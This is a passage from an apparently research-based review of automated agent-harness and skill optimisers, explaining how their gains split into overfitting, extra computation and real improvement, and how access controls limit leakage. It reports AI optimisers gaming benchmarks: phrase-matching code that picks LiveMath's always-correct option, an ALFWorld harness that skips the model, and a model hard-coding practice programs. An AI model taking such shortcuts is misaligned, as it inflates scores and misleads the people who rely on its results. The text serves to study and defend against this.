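| The other three | 3 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| All | 21 | 8.4 | 4.5 |

About half of the average gain survived on unseen tasks. Only a third survived on SpreadsheetBench, while HealthBench skills kept nearly all of theirs, even though the test questions came from medical specialties absent from the search set. It isn't clear why the results differed, and six benchmarks are too few to find out.

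The averages are more informative than the count of 5, 13 and 3, because a very small difference in score can separate skills that kept all of their gain from skills that kept part of it. Three of the five skills that kept everything are HealthBench skills with a retention between 0.1 and 0.4 points, and a fourth is in that group because of one extra success among 17 test tasks. Some of the loss is also due to luck, because a skill is more likely to be among the 21 if it got lucky on the search tasks, and that luck would not repeat on new tasks even if all its advice were sound.

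#### Two edits with similar training gains

The study follows two edits from one run of SkillOpt, a method that revises a single document of instructions. The run used RBioBench, a benchmark of clinical and biological data analysis, with 40 search tasks and 40 test tasks, so each task is worth 2.5 points in its set.

| Edit | Change on search tasks | Change on test tasks | Test minus search |
|---|---|---|---|
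| Round 2: check that every required file exists and has the right number of rows and columns | +2.5 | +10.0 | +7.5 |
| Round 9: always create a summary file | +5.0 | −5.0 | −10.0 |

The round 2 edit gained one search task and four test tasks. The round 9 edit, which produced the summary-file rule mentioned earlier, gained two search tasks and lost two test tasks. An optimiser that ranked the edits by their effect on the search set would have preferred the harmful one. Two edits from one run can't show how common this is, and a change of two tasks could be partly chance, but the example shows that a small gain on the search set is weak evidence of a gain on the test set.

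Reading the edits did not help much either. A language model that saw only the text predicted that both edits would do harm. A line in the round 2 edit that names a particular file, `summary.csv`, may have misled it. Over 45 edits, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the real effects on SpreadsheetBench and about zero with those on RBioBench. It was much better at judging finished skills. In 108 of 126 pairs of skills from the same benchmark, the one it rated higher also had the higher test score. Bad rules presumably become easier to recognise once many have accumulated in one document.

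The study's remedy, Generalizable Skill Optimization, improves a guide on how to write skills. The model uses the guide to write a new skill for each task and discards that skill afterward, so filenames and column names from one task can't end up in the instructions for another. The method had the highest test score on all six benchmarks, beating the best of the others by 4.3 to 22.5 points. However, it also checks its output and may retry once on each test task, which the other methods don't do, so some of its lead could come from the extra attempt.

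### From Python to other languages

A test set drawn from the same source as the search set is a fairly easy test of transfer. Wang, Ge and colleagues also used a harder one. Their tasks come from SWE-rebench, a collection of real software bugs that gains new tasks every month. The optimisers learned from 110 Python tasks, with 50 more for validation. One test set has 108 later Python tasks. The other has 107 even newer tasks in Go, Java, Python, Rust and TypeScript, only 20 of them in Python.

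Wang, Ge and colleagues ran each of the four published optimisers alone and then with their add-on, VERSE. VERSE lets the optimiser try a draft edit on search tasks before submitting it, replay a recorded failure, and change a single step to see whether it caused the failure. Between rounds, the optimiser can also revise its own instructions and tools. The table shows each final harness's gain in points over the starting harness, which solved 34.0% of the Python set and 27.4% of the five-language set.

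| Optimiser | Alone, Python | Alone, five languages | With VERSE, Python | With VERSE, five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | +5.2 | +1.2 | +8.3 | +10.3 |
| Lin and colleagues' system | 0.0 | −1.2 | +1.2 | +2.8 |
| Self-Harness | −4.3 | +1.9 | +0.9 | +2.8 |
| HarnessX | −1.2 | 0.0 | +1.9 | +10.3 |

Meta-Harness was the only optimiser that clearly improved on the starting harness without VERSE, and most of its gain disappeared on the newer tasks. With VERSE, its best harness solved 42.3% of the Python set and 37.7% of the five-language set, so the whole gain carried over. Averaged over the four optimisers, adding VERSE raised accuracy in every language, by about 10 points in Go and Java but only 2 in Rust.

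The smaller differences in the table mean little. In the HarnessX row, no revision passed validation and the starting harness was kept, so the −1.2 comes from measuring the same harness twice. Each row also comes from a single search, and the result depends on which version is picked. Meta-Harness's last version scored 3.4 points above the starting harness on the five-language set, but the version selected by validation gained only 1.2. The two gains of 10.3 points are too large for these effects to explain, but they come from VERSE's developers, who rebuilt the competing systems themselves.

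Plain search may often achieve so little because the optimiser misjudges the effects of its edits. In the logs, it named the failing tasks it expected each edit to fix, and only one in ten of them passed in the next round. Across 18 runs, the edits fixed 148 validation tasks and broke 134, even after the experimenters excluded the half of all changes in task results that did not recur on a second attempt. An optimiser that reads one result per task will therefore often credit an edit with a lucky success and miss much of the damage the edit does elsewhere.

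Harnesses transferred worst when the kind of task changed. Wang, Ge and colleagues took harnesses that the four optimisers had developed on SWE-rebench and ran them unchanged on Terminal-Bench 2. All four scored between 28.5% and 36.3%, below the starting harness's 37.1%.

Other work has found gains that hold up better on unseen tasks. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an optimiser rewrote the code of an agent that improves programs for machine learning and related problems. The agent saw only public scores while working on a task, and the experimenters accepted a rewrite only if it raised the average score on private data. In eight days, the optimiser proposed 99 rewrites. The seven that were accepted raised the average from 0.703 to 0.778.

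The 0.778 is the best of many scores on the same private data, so it is probably a little too high. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran the agents on four outside benchmarks not used in the selection. One covered weather forecasting, a subject absent from the selection tasks. Both later versions they tested beat the original agent on all four benchmarks. The final version beat the earlier of the two on only two benchmarks, so the last improvements in the selection score did not all carry over.

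### When the new tasks are harder

Several of these comparisons use an unrevised agent to correct for differences in test-task difficulty, as in the worked example on inflation. Without that correction, the results would be very different.

| Agent and tasks | First set | New tasks | Change | Change for the unrevised agent | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSkill's skill, SpreadsheetBench | 60.0 | 30.0 | −30.0 | −15.0 | −15.0 |
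| Meta-Harness, Python to five languages | 39.2 | 28.7 | −10.5 | −6.5 | −4.0 |
| EvoSkill's skill, RBioBench clinical tasks | 45.0 | 64.7 | +19.7 | +16.3 | +3.4 |

Half of the 30-point drop on SpreadsheetBench would have occurred without any skill. The bottom row shows the opposite error. The new tasks are easier, which accounts for most of why the skill seems to work far better on them than on the tasks it was written for.

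The correction is not always available. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) reports a raw gap on 21 long engineering tasks. In each task, the agent itself spends hours improving a program, a trained model or a design using cases it can inspect, and the grader then scores the result on hidden cases with the same formula. Across 14 models with eight attempts each, the solutions scored 17.6 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones.

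Cole and colleagues warn that such a gap does not by itself show overfitting. On two tasks, the hidden cases come from other machines or other regions by design, and the gaps are 67 and 70 points. Without those two tasks, the average gap falls to 12.3 points. Some other tasks provide cases with their answers, which makes it easier to score well on those cases. Where the provided and hidden cases are of the same kind, the average gap is 10.6 points.

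Good reference designs allowed a direct check on one task, in which agents designed low-cost concrete buildings that had to meet a structural code. When Cole and colleagues moved from provided to hidden buildings, the agents' scores fell by 0.107 more, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those of the best-known designs. The hidden cases may be harder in general, but that can't explain the extra drop. About half of it was associated with building size, which carries more weight in the hidden set, so even this figure overstates how far the agents had overfitted.

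Some failures clearly came from fitting the provided cases. When asked to speed up MicroPython, a small version of Python, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote shortcuts for individual practice programs instead of improving the interpreter. On the eight software tasks, about one attempt in seven passed every check on the provided cases but scored zero on the hidden ones.

If the hidden cases were only harder, similar agents should lose similar numbers of points on them. Thirteen of the 14 models scored 10 to 22 points lower on the hidden cases than on the provided ones, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 35 points lower and fell from fifth place to eighth. Most of that difference came from tasks in which the agent writes programs that rebuild machine parts from drawings or scans. In one of these tasks, Argon's best attempt reproduced two example parts perfectly but scored 0.14 and 0.00 on two hidden parts of the same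 kinds.

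## Separating overfitting from extra computation and real improvement

A held-out test measures how much of a gain carries over to other tasks, but it doesn't identify the cause. An evolved harness may call the model ten times per task where the original called it once. It may also exploit a pattern found throughout the benchmark, including the held-out tasks. In both cases the gain can carry over even though the agent has not become better at the work.

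*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing a gain on the search set into overfitting, extra computation and a remainder, which may include real improvement.

### The procedure

The method needs the original harness, the evolved harness and one set of tasks. An analysis agent follows written instructions, and a person checks its work at steps 2 and 3.

1. Run both harnesses on the same tasks and test whether the gain is statistically significant. Ding and colleagues use a paired bootstrap, which resamples the tasks many times and recalculates the difference between the harnesses. If the gain could easily be noise, the procedure stops here.
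2. Compare how much computation the harnesses use, in model calls or tokens. If the evolved harness uses more, give the original the same amount, for example by running it several times per task and taking a majority vote.
3. Search the evolved harness's code, prompts and logs for shortcuts that exploit the benchmark. Disable each one with the smallest change that works, and leave everything else in place.
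4. Score the two modified harnesses and compare them.

The four scores give three differences:

T (test-time scaling) = compute-matched original − original

O (overfitting) = evolved − evolved with shortcuts disabled

G (remainder) = evolved with shortcuts disabled − compute-matched original

The two intermediate scores cancel when we add the three terms, so T + O + G = evolved − original, which is the whole gain.

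Suppose the original harness scores 40 and the evolved one 80. With the same computation as the evolved harness, the original scores 50. With its shortcuts disabled, the evolved harness scores 55. Then T = 50 − 40 = 10, O = 80 − 55 = 25 and G = 55 − 50 = 5. Only 5 of the 40 points gained, or 12.5%, could come from a better harness design.

The remainder can also be negative. If the evolved harness scored 45 without its shortcuts, O would be 35 and G would be −5, so the developer would have scored higher by running the original harness more often. Ding and colleagues avoid publishing negative shares by capping O at 100% of the gain, capping T at whatever O leaves, and assigning the rest to G. In this example they would report 87.5% overfitting, 12.5% test-time scaling and no remainder, although T is 25% of the gain.

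### Results on four benchmarks

Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 settings, each a combination of optimiser, benchmark and model. Sixteen used Meta-Harness, six used SkillOpt, and three used Lin and colleagues' system. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the revisions in all 25. The agents ran on 11 models, nine of them Qwen models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters.

The gain was significant in 21 settings. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and test-time scaling for 14%. Together they accounted for more than half of the gain in 14 settings. The table shows the average of the published shares for each benchmark.

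| Benchmark | Settings with a significant gain | Overfitting (O) | Test-time scaling (T) | Remainder (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household chores) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (research-level mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (producing many varied answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |
| All | 21 | 54% | 14% | 32% |

The 54% depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, because ALFWorld and LiveMath supply 13 of the 21 settings. If each benchmark counted equally, the shares would be 44% overfitting, 22% test-time scaling and 34% remainder. Neither set of figures is a good guess for a benchmark outside these four.

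CREATE rewards large sets of valid and varied answers, so an optimiser can raise the score by having the model answer more often. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Meta-Harness produced a harness that makes 20 calls per question. With the same budget, the original harness achieved 49% of the gain. For a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, the original harness with extra calls beat the evolved one. Gains from extra calls do carry over to new questions, and a user willing to pay for the calls may want them, but the user could get these gains without running a search.

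On SWE-bench Verified, most of the gain remained after adjusting for overfitting and extra computation. One 30-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 16 more of the 48 search tasks, and 94% of that gain remained after the adjustments. Its updated harness checked for a general failure to parse the model's commands, which is unrelated to particular bugs.

The harness for a 4-billion-parameter model mixed real improvement with overfitting. It warned the model when a command had failed to change any file, which should help on any codebase. It also warned the model to trim any patch that added at least 12 lines or deleted at least 8. The optimiser had derived those limits from the search tasks, where successful fixes tended to be small. Disabling the patch-size rule removed 23% of the gain. On another project, the rule could lead the model to abandon a correct but longer fix.

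### Shortcuts that held-out tasks share

The LiveMath shortcut began as a safeguard in *LiveMathematicianBench* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a set of multiple-choice questions based on theorems from recent papers. A model can sometimes find the answer by checking each option against the question instead of deriving it. To prevent this, He, Yu and colleagues replaced the correct option on some questions with a statement that one of the other options is correct, "but a stronger result can be proven". Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 67.4% of the ordinary questions correctly but only 17.6% of the altered ones, below the 20% expected from guessing among the five options.

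The statement works as a safeguard only while a model has no information about how He and colleagues used it. It appears in 21 of the 35 search questions in Ding and colleagues' split and is the right answer every time. An optimiser with access to results can detect this quickly, and all three did. Meta-Harness wrote code that looks for the phrase and returns that option. SkillOpt made the option the default choice in its skill, and Lin and colleagues' system added a rule about it to the prompt. If He and colleagues had also used the statement as a wrong option on some questions, choosing it whenever it appeared would not have worked.

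The 124 held-out questions have the same flaw. The option appears in 53 of them and is again always right. Meta-Harness's harness for a 0.8-billion-parameter model answered all 53 correctly without calling the model and got 22 of the other 71 right, for a total of 75 of 124, or 60%. The best model that He and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 43.5% on the full benchmark. Judged by held-out score alone, a tiny model would therefore appear to have overtaken a frontier one at research mathematics.

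Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, found the same pattern with another optimiser, Trace2Skill, which distils a skill from successful and failed attempts. Its LiveMath skill raised a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 11.2% to 71.5% on the 53 questions with the option, but lowered it from 52.7% to 43.7% on the other 71. Over all 124 questions the score rose from about 35% to 56%, so an ordinary held-out test would have shown a 21-point gain even though the agent had become worse at the questions without the option. Jin and colleagues chose this grouping after seeing the results and didn't test the rule separately from the rest of the skill. The rule can't apply where the option is absent, so something else in the 2,603-word skill probably caused the loss.

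The flaw also affects how to read earlier results. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method raised GPT-5.5's held-out LiveMath score from 37.6% to 66.9%. An agent can get 43% of Ding and colleagues' test questions right by choosing the option wherever it appears. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.5's skill used the shortcut. Separate scores for questions with and without the option would show how much of the 29-point gain reflects better mathematics.

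ALFWorld is a text simulation in which an agent does chores such as heating an egg and putting it on a table. With Meta-Harness, agents built on five models all reached 100% on the 50 search games. For the two smallest models, which had won no games before, the evolved harness never called the model. One of these harnesses grew from 66 to 503 lines of code. It matched the wording of each task against fixed templates, looked up likely locations in a table of 47 objects, and followed set recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning.

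Ding and colleagues had tried to make the held-out games different. Of the 120 test games, 75 involved kinds of task that were absent from the search games, and another 20 took place in bedrooms, which were also absent. The harness with no model calls still won 93.3% of the 120. Its fixed rules continued to work because the new games used the same simulator, object names and task wording. The templates would match nothing in a simulator with different wording.

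### Learned from results or known beforehand

The cooling recipe probably didn't come from search results, since none of the search games involved cooling. Some validation games did, but Meta-Harness's optimiser saw only the total validation score. Ding and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.8 already knew ALFWorld, a public benchmark since 2021, and wrote that knowledge into the harness. Some of it could also be common sense, such as the fact that a fridge cools things.

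The LiveMath rule looks more like something learned from results. Jin and colleagues had the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model write a skill from the training questions in a single call, without seeing any attempts. That skill lowered the average LiveMath score of four models from 39.1% to 37.6%, while the Trace2Skill version raised it to about 47%. The comparison isn't decisive, because a stronger model might have spotted the pattern from the questions and answers alone.

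Limiting feedback makes it harder for the optimiser to discover during the search that one option is always right, but does nothing about a recipe it had before the search began. To separate these two sources of shortcuts, an experimenter could have the optimiser write a harness before it receives any results, and treat whatever it gets right at that stage as prior knowledge. Changing the simulator's object names and commands would then show how much of that knowledge is specific to the benchmark.

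Relying on prior knowledge can be acceptable. People also build agents by writing down what they know, and a company that needed an agent for this exact simulator would be glad to have a program that wins 93% of games with no model to pay for. The score is misleading as evidence that the small model has learned to plan, or that the optimiser can improve agents in environments it has never seen.

### How firm the bounds are

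Ding and colleagues treat O as a lower bound on overfitting, because the method can only remove shortcuts that the analysis agent finds and can disable cleanly. Any shortcuts it misses stay in G, so G is an upper bound on real improvement. For two SWE-bench harnesses, the method assigned all of the gain on the search set to the remainder, G, yet both did worse than the original harness on held-out tasks.

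Luck probably explains part of this. Those two gains were only four and six tasks out of 48. The evolved harness is also the best of many candidates, and the bootstrap comparison with the original doesn't account for the others. A reviewer can't remove selection luck by disabling code, so it stays in the remainder. The losses may be partly luck too, since the held-out set had only 50 tasks. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes a better design for the same benchmark, with 50 search tasks and the other 450 held out. If a harness solves half of its tasks, the standard error of its score is about 7 points on 50 tasks and 2.4 points on 450.

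Neither bound is strict, because the comparison can also err in the other direction:

- On SWE-bench, the 4-billion-parameter model's evolved harness used 1.44 times as many calls as the original. To match it, Ding and colleagues changed the original's score from pass@2 to pass@3. Both scores rely on the hidden tests to pick a passing attempt, so T may credit the original with a gain that it could not achieve in use. That makes G too small.
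- On CREATE, Lin and colleagues' system raised the average from 1.04 to 2.46 calls per question. The compute-matched original made three, so it had a larger budget than the harness it was supposed to match.
- Disabling a shortcut can increase the computation that the evolved harness uses. The LiveMath harness makes no calls when it finds the telltale option and several when it doesn't. If it makes five calls on 14 of 35 questions and none on the rest, it averages two per question, and the original also gets two. With the shortcut disabled, the evolved harness makes five calls on every question, and any benefit from the extra three counts as a better design.

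Someone also has to decide what counts as a shortcut. Ding and colleagues count a mechanism as one if it exploits a pattern specific to the benchmark instead of improving the agent's ability to do the intended task. The phrase-matching code in LiveMath is clearly a shortcut by that definition. The prompt from Lin and colleagues' system is a less clear case. Ding and colleagues describe its rule as an instruction to choose the option without solving the problem, and they attribute the whole gain to overfitting. But the rule in the excerpt they print is to choose the option if a stronger true statement exists, which is what the option means. Since models tend to reject that option wrongly, a reviewer could call the advice a legitimate correction.

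In ALFWorld, a rule that food is heated in the microwave also depends on the intended task. It is a shortcut if the benchmark is meant to test planning in general, but useful knowledge if the agent will work in that simulator. A reviewer therefore has to decide what the benchmark is for before judging the code. Ding and colleagues do not report how often independent reviewers would agree.

### What a validation set achieved

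In all 16 Meta-Harness settings, Ding and colleagues also tested whether choosing the final harness by validation score reduces overfitting. They ran both the harness with the best search score and the one with the best validation score on the held-out tasks. During the search, the optimiser had access to total validation scores but not to results for individual validation tasks.

The harness chosen by validation did better on the held-out tasks in 10 settings and worse in 6. If validation made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 45% of the time. The average changes are more encouraging on ALFWorld and SWE-bench, where scores rose by 8.0 and 8.5 points, but the average rose by only 0.8 points on LiveMath and fell slightly on CREATE.

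Validation was unlikely to help much on LiveMath, because the validation questions also contain the option that is always right. A harness that exploits this option scores high on all three sets. SkillOpt accepts only edits that raise the validation score, yet it still adopted the rule of choosing that option. Validation may have helped more on ALFWorld because its validation games covered all six kinds of task, while the search games covered only three.

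Small validation sets can also cause good work to be rejected. In one of Jin and colleagues' experiments, on questions that require searching Wikipedia, Trace2Skill discarded a new skill because it scored 0.50 on 20 validation questions and the existing one scored 0.55, a difference of one question. On 300 test questions, the discarded skill scored 60.6 and the existing one scored 49.0.

Testing on a different benchmark can reveal shortcuts that work on every split of the original one. In *TransHarness*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) used several optimisers to improve an agent on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, then tested it on the 113 tasks of DeepSWE, a separate coding benchmark. One of the optimisers, Meta-Harness, improved the agent on the SWE-bench Pro tasks but lowered its DeepSWE score from 73.2% to 69.0%. Two other published optimisers each raised the DeepSWE score by 0.3 points, and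 Xia and colleagues' own method raised it by 3.2.

The methods differed mainly in how often they caused previously successful attempts to fail. Meta-Harness's version lost 16.8 points this way, against 9.7 for Xia and colleagues' method. Their gains from repairing failed attempts were almost the same, at 12.7 and 13.0 points respectively. An agent that already solves 73% of its tasks has far more successes to lose than failures to repair, so a revision can produce a gain only if it leaves most of the agent's behaviour unchanged.

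## Limiting what an optimiser can see while it builds an agent

In most of the searches described so far, the optimiser could read every result and trajectory from the search set. Three optimisers learned this way that one option in a mathematics benchmark was always right. The table lists seven ways experimenters can withhold some of this information, roughly from the loosest to the strictest. Most systems combine several.

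| Design | What the optimiser sees | What it cannot see | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate splits | Everything about the search tasks | The test tasks | Patterns that run through the whole benchmark |
| Altered training copies | A version of each task with other data | The original task's data and tests | Whatever the copy and the original share |
| Restricted file access | Files in its own workspace | Tests and solutions stored elsewhere | Answers on the web or in the model's memory |
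| Pass or fail only | One verdict per attempt | Test code and error messages | Information that adds up over many attempts |
| Fixed number of oracle calls | A few verdicts or scores | Any further results | Whatever the permitted calls reveal |
| Substitute tests | Tests that a model writes from the instructions | The real tests | Real results, if they decide when the search stops |
| No oracle | Instructions, input files and public material | All tests, solutions and results | Published or memorised answers |

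### A disclosure policy for each set of tasks

*HarnessOpt-Bench* states its restrictions formally. The optimiser sends a harness *H* and a set of tasks *Q* to an evaluation server, which runs the agent and produces

F(*H*, *Q*) → (*ŝ*, *φ*)

Here *ŝ* is the average score, and *φ* contains the result and trajectory for each task. A disclosure policy π determines how much of this the optimiser receives:

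- π(development tasks) = *ŝ* and *φ*
- π(validation tasks) = *ŝ* only
- π(test tasks) = nothing

The server scores the test tasks once, after the optimiser has nominated its final harness. Until then the test data are absent from the optimiser's machine, so keeping them hidden doesn't depend on the optimiser following an instruction. The optimiser has a budget of four full passes over the development tasks and four over the validation tasks. A separate cap on the number of calls hardly matters, because a single call can cover many tasks. The median optimiser used 82% of its task budget in only 8 calls.

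The policy as written has a gap, because the optimiser may request an average validation score on any subset of the tasks and can therefore get a single task's result by choosing a subset of one. Requiring a minimum subset size would mostly close this gap. The gap probably had little effect on the published results, because there were so few calls per run.

The benchmark scores an optimiser by the share of the possible improvement that it achieved on the test tasks:

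gain = (final score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

The best average gain on OfficeQA, a set of questions about documents, was 0.63 with Claude Opus 5. The starting harness scored 34.1%, so closing 0.63 of the gap to 100% gives a score of about 34.1 + 0.63 × 65.9 = 75.6%. On Terminal-Bench, the best average gain was 0.29, which corresponds to a rise from 24.1% to about 46%. An optimiser can therefore improve a harness substantially on tasks it has never seen. But the starting harnesses were deliberately basic, so these gains are weak evidence of how much a well-developed harness could improve.

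In most runs, the final harness scored lower on the test tasks than the best validation score from the search. Selection luck may explain this, but the test tasks may also be harder. *HarnessOpt-Bench* calls its design "hack-resistant, not hackproof" because repeated feedback can still reward strategies that suit one fixed evaluation. It suggests varying the tasks, tools and grading code slightly between runs.

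Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoAgentBench*, apply a similar policy to methods that turn past trajectories into skills, prompts or stored cases. Their benchmark has 528 training tasks and 267 test tasks in web research, programming contests, software repair and office work. Access depends on the role:

| Role | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Builders of the benchmark | Questions, correct answers and trajectories | Questions, correct answers and trajectories |
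| Method that learns from experience | Questions, results, metadata and trajectories | Nothing |
| Agent during the scored run | Whatever the method wrote about them | The task itself |

The builders needed the wider access to design the split. They extracted reusable procedures, such as a way to check a search result, from trajectories on every task. Then they chose test tasks that each share at least one procedure with a training task, so if a method fails to improve the agent, the reason can't be that the training tasks were irrelevant to the test.

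None of the three automatic methods improved the agent in all six combinations of harness and model. Skills the builders wrote themselves raised scores in all four domains. But the builders also chose which skill each test task received, so those gains show the effect of well-chosen advice rather than what an optimiser can achieve with restricted access.

### SkillEvolver's altered copies

A skill for a particular kind of task raises a difficulty that a random split doesn't solve. SkillsBench has one example of each task, so an optimiser that practises on it has already seen what the benchmark will score. *SkillEvolver* therefore practises on an altered copy:

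1. A separate program generates the training copy. The copy has the same structure, test format and kind of output as the original, but different data and filenames, and sometimes a different subject.
2. The author, a coding agent, writes four different strategies for the copy. Four fresh agents try one each. For any value that might differ in another version of the task, at least one strategy must work the value out instead of copying it.
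3. The author compares the successful and failed attempts and writes a skill.
4. An auditor checks the skill.
5. Fresh agents attempt the copy again with the skill installed, and the author corrects whatever misled them.
6. The author picks a version using results from the copy. Five fresh agents then attempt the original task with it, and their pass rate is the reported score.

A workspace whitelist keeps the author away from the original task, its tests and the human-written skill, which are all stored outside the run's folder. Before every tool call, a small program checks which file or folder the call would touch and rejects the call if that is outside the run's folder. The program follows symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, so the author can't use one to get around the check.

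The author does have access to the copy's oracle, but it may open the tests only if the trajectories don't explain why attempts failed, and the reference solution only if the tests leave the matter unclear. Because this material belongs to a training task, reading it is ordinary learning. The author itself decides whether it is still uncertain, so the rule discourages routine reading but doesn't prevent it.

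The auditor runs in a new session and never sees the author's reasoning or the original task. It receives the skill, the copy's instructions and data, and the trajectories with their results. Its checks look for several signs of overfitting:

- a string of four or more characters that matches a filename, field name or value in the training data
- a script that reads a fixed column or spreadsheet tab without first looking up what the file contains
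- a script of more than 400 lines, which is probably a packaged solution
- a firm instruction that nothing in the trajectories supports
- a constant that could change between versions of the task, without advice to work it out again

The auditor also checks for useful scripts that agents never run, which are a failure of the skill but not a leak. When the auditor finds a serious fault, the author has to revise the skill.

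These controls didn't remove every reference to the benchmark. On a household chore-planning task, the first skill was correct, but the agents never loaded it. The author rewrote its short description to name the SkillsBench task and warn of a particular error. All five agents then loaded the skill, and the pass rate rose from 0 to 100%. The skill's instructions may be general, but an agent given a similar chore under another name might again fail to load them.

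The controls also don't apply to the people who built the system. *SkillEvolver* explains that some of the auditor's checks came from studying failures on these same benchmark tasks. The rules are general, such as putting the main script at the top of the skill, so any score inflation from them is probably small.

#### Results, and a baseline that read everything

With Claude Opus 4.6, the learned skills scored 48.2% on 83 SkillsBench tasks after one round of practice and 56.9% after two. Human-written skills scored 43.6%, and the model scored 29.9% with no skill. The learned skills did better than the human-written ones on 24 tasks, worse on 21 and equally well on 38, so their higher average comes from large gains on a minority of tasks.

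*SkillEvolver* skipped 20 tasks that the model could already do and carried over a baseline rate for them. Its domain scores cover only tasks with measured runs and average about 64%, weighted by domain size. The exact headline figure therefore depends on how the study counted the remaining tasks.

One baseline, adapted from Anthropic's skill-creator, a skill for writing other skills, had fuller access to the training oracles and scored only 33.9%. One of its agents read the copy's tests and solution in full before any writing began.

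The comparison doesn't show that reading the answers made the skills worse, because the two methods also wrote skills differently. The baseline used the same training copies and whitelist, but it made no practice attempts in the benchmark's own containers, received no pass-or-fail results from them, and did not install each draft for fresh agents to try there. Any of these differences could explain the gap. SkillEvolver's author could also open the same tests and solutions when uncertain, so the comparison isn't between full access and none. To isolate the effect of access, an experimenter would have to run the same authoring procedure twice and change only the access rule.

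#### The court form

An altered copy of a task prevents the author from storing the original's answers, but it is still only one example. For example, one SkillsBench task is to fill in a California small-claims form from a description of a case, and its training copy used a medical intake form instead.

The agent passed all four attempts without a skill and failed all five with the learned skill. Most of the skill was correct, including how to tick boxes in a PDF, and the output still passed 43 of the 47 individual tests. The other four failed because of an instruction in the skill to fill in only the fields mentioned in the description and leave the rest empty. That works on the medical form, but the court form has questions that the agent must answer "no" when the description doesn't mention them.

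A second round of practice made the rule firmer, because the medical form offered no evidence against it. The auditor had no reason to object, since the rule contains no name or value from the training data. *SkillEvolver* suggests training on several domains. The author would probably have seen the rule fail if given both a medical and a legal form to practise on.

### Pass or fail, with substitute tests

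SkillEvolver needs a program that can generate a good copy of each task. *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the optimiser work on the original task but hides its tests. The optimiser is given the instructions, the input files and some background documents. A second model, in a separate session, writes substitute tests from the same material and the optimiser's output. This verifier is not shown the skill or the optimiser's reasoning, so it is less likely to repeat the optimiser's mistakes.

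If the output fails the substitute tests, the verifier explains what went wrong and the optimiser revises the skill. If it passes, the system runs the skill again in a fresh environment and applies the real tests. The optimiser receives only a pass or fail result from these. If the result is a fail, the verifier writes harder substitute tests and the cycle continues. The system can use the real tests at most five times per task.

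One task was to find a planet's orbital period, correct to five decimal places, from measurements of a star's brightness. The verifier computed its own estimate and accepted any answer within 1% of it. A skill passed all 15 substitute tests but only three of the four real ones, because its answer wasn't precise enough. Two rounds later, the verifier rejected the optimiser's answer of 3.24156 days because its own method gave 3.24158, although the optimiser's answer was more accurate. A substitute test can therefore be too lenient or too strict, depending on what the model that writes it can work out.

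It is also unclear how much feedback the optimiser received in this task. According to Zhang and colleagues, it abandoned its first algorithm after "repeated 75%" results from the real tests. If the optimiser saw that figure, it received more information than a pass-or-fail verdict. In their description of the algorithm, it receives only the verdict, but the system also uses the share of real tests passed to decide which version of the skill to keep.

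On 85 SkillsBench tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 71.1% with the learned skills, 53.5% with human-written ones and 30.6% with none. The system used the real tests 2.4 times per task on average. If the feedback was only pass or fail, the system got just two or three bits of information per task, but that information was about the same task the skill would be scored on. The system could also use it to decide when to stop, which is the advantage that Huang and colleagues objected to in experiments on self-correction.

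For 75 of the 85 tasks (88%), the search produced a skill that passed all the real tests once. Over five fresh runs, the average pass rate was 71.1%. Reporting the fresh runs removed the effect of luck in that first pass, but not the effect of any tailoring of a skill to its task.

### A learned rubric and a few oracle calls

The Ladder algorithm limits how much a developer learns from each score, and another approach is to limit the number of scores. *SkillLift* (Kang and Wen, 2026) does this mainly to save money, because every real test requires a complete agent run. Between real tests, it judges skills with a rubric of 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria that a model can check by reading the skill.

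Each criterion has a positive weight if it describes a merit and a negative one if it describes a flaw. The rubric score is

(sum of the weights that apply − lowest possible sum) / (highest possible sum − lowest possible sum)

If a rubric has merits worth 3 and 2 and a flaw worth −2, the possible sums run from −2 to 5. A skill with only the first merit has a sum of 3, which rescales to (3 + 2) / (5 + 2) = 0.71.

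In each of up to three rounds, the system writes three new skills and revises them to raise their rubric scores. It then runs them on the task and scores the results with the real tests. Together with the previous best skill, this gives four skills ranked in two ways, by the rubric and by the real tests. The system compares the rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / number of pairs

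Four skills form six pairs. If the rankings disagree about one pair, τ is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. The system requires at least 0.9, so a single reversed pair triggers a revision of the rubric. The next round uses the revised rubric, which therefore carries some information from the real tests.

The model that revises the rubric also receives the real scores and, optionally, other feedback from the tests. Its prompt forbids it from inferring hidden answers or expected outputs, but unlike a whitelist, this instruction works only if the model follows it.

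On 87 SkillsBench tasks, GPT-5.4 mini scored 62.5% with the resulting skills, 41.4% with human-written ones and 29.9% with none. When Kang and Wen did not revise the rubric to match the real tests, the model scored only 42.5%, slightly more than with human-written skills.

The real tests also choose the winner, and the reported figure is the best skill's score on the same task. Selection luck can be large here. Suppose the nine new skills are equally good and each passes half of its runs. With three runs per skill, the chance that at least one passes all three is

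1 − (1 − 0.5³)⁹ = 70%

Scoring the winner on fresh runs would remove this luck. Kang and Wen show three such runs for one task, all successful, but do not say whether their averages also come from fresh runs.

### Tests built from outside knowledge

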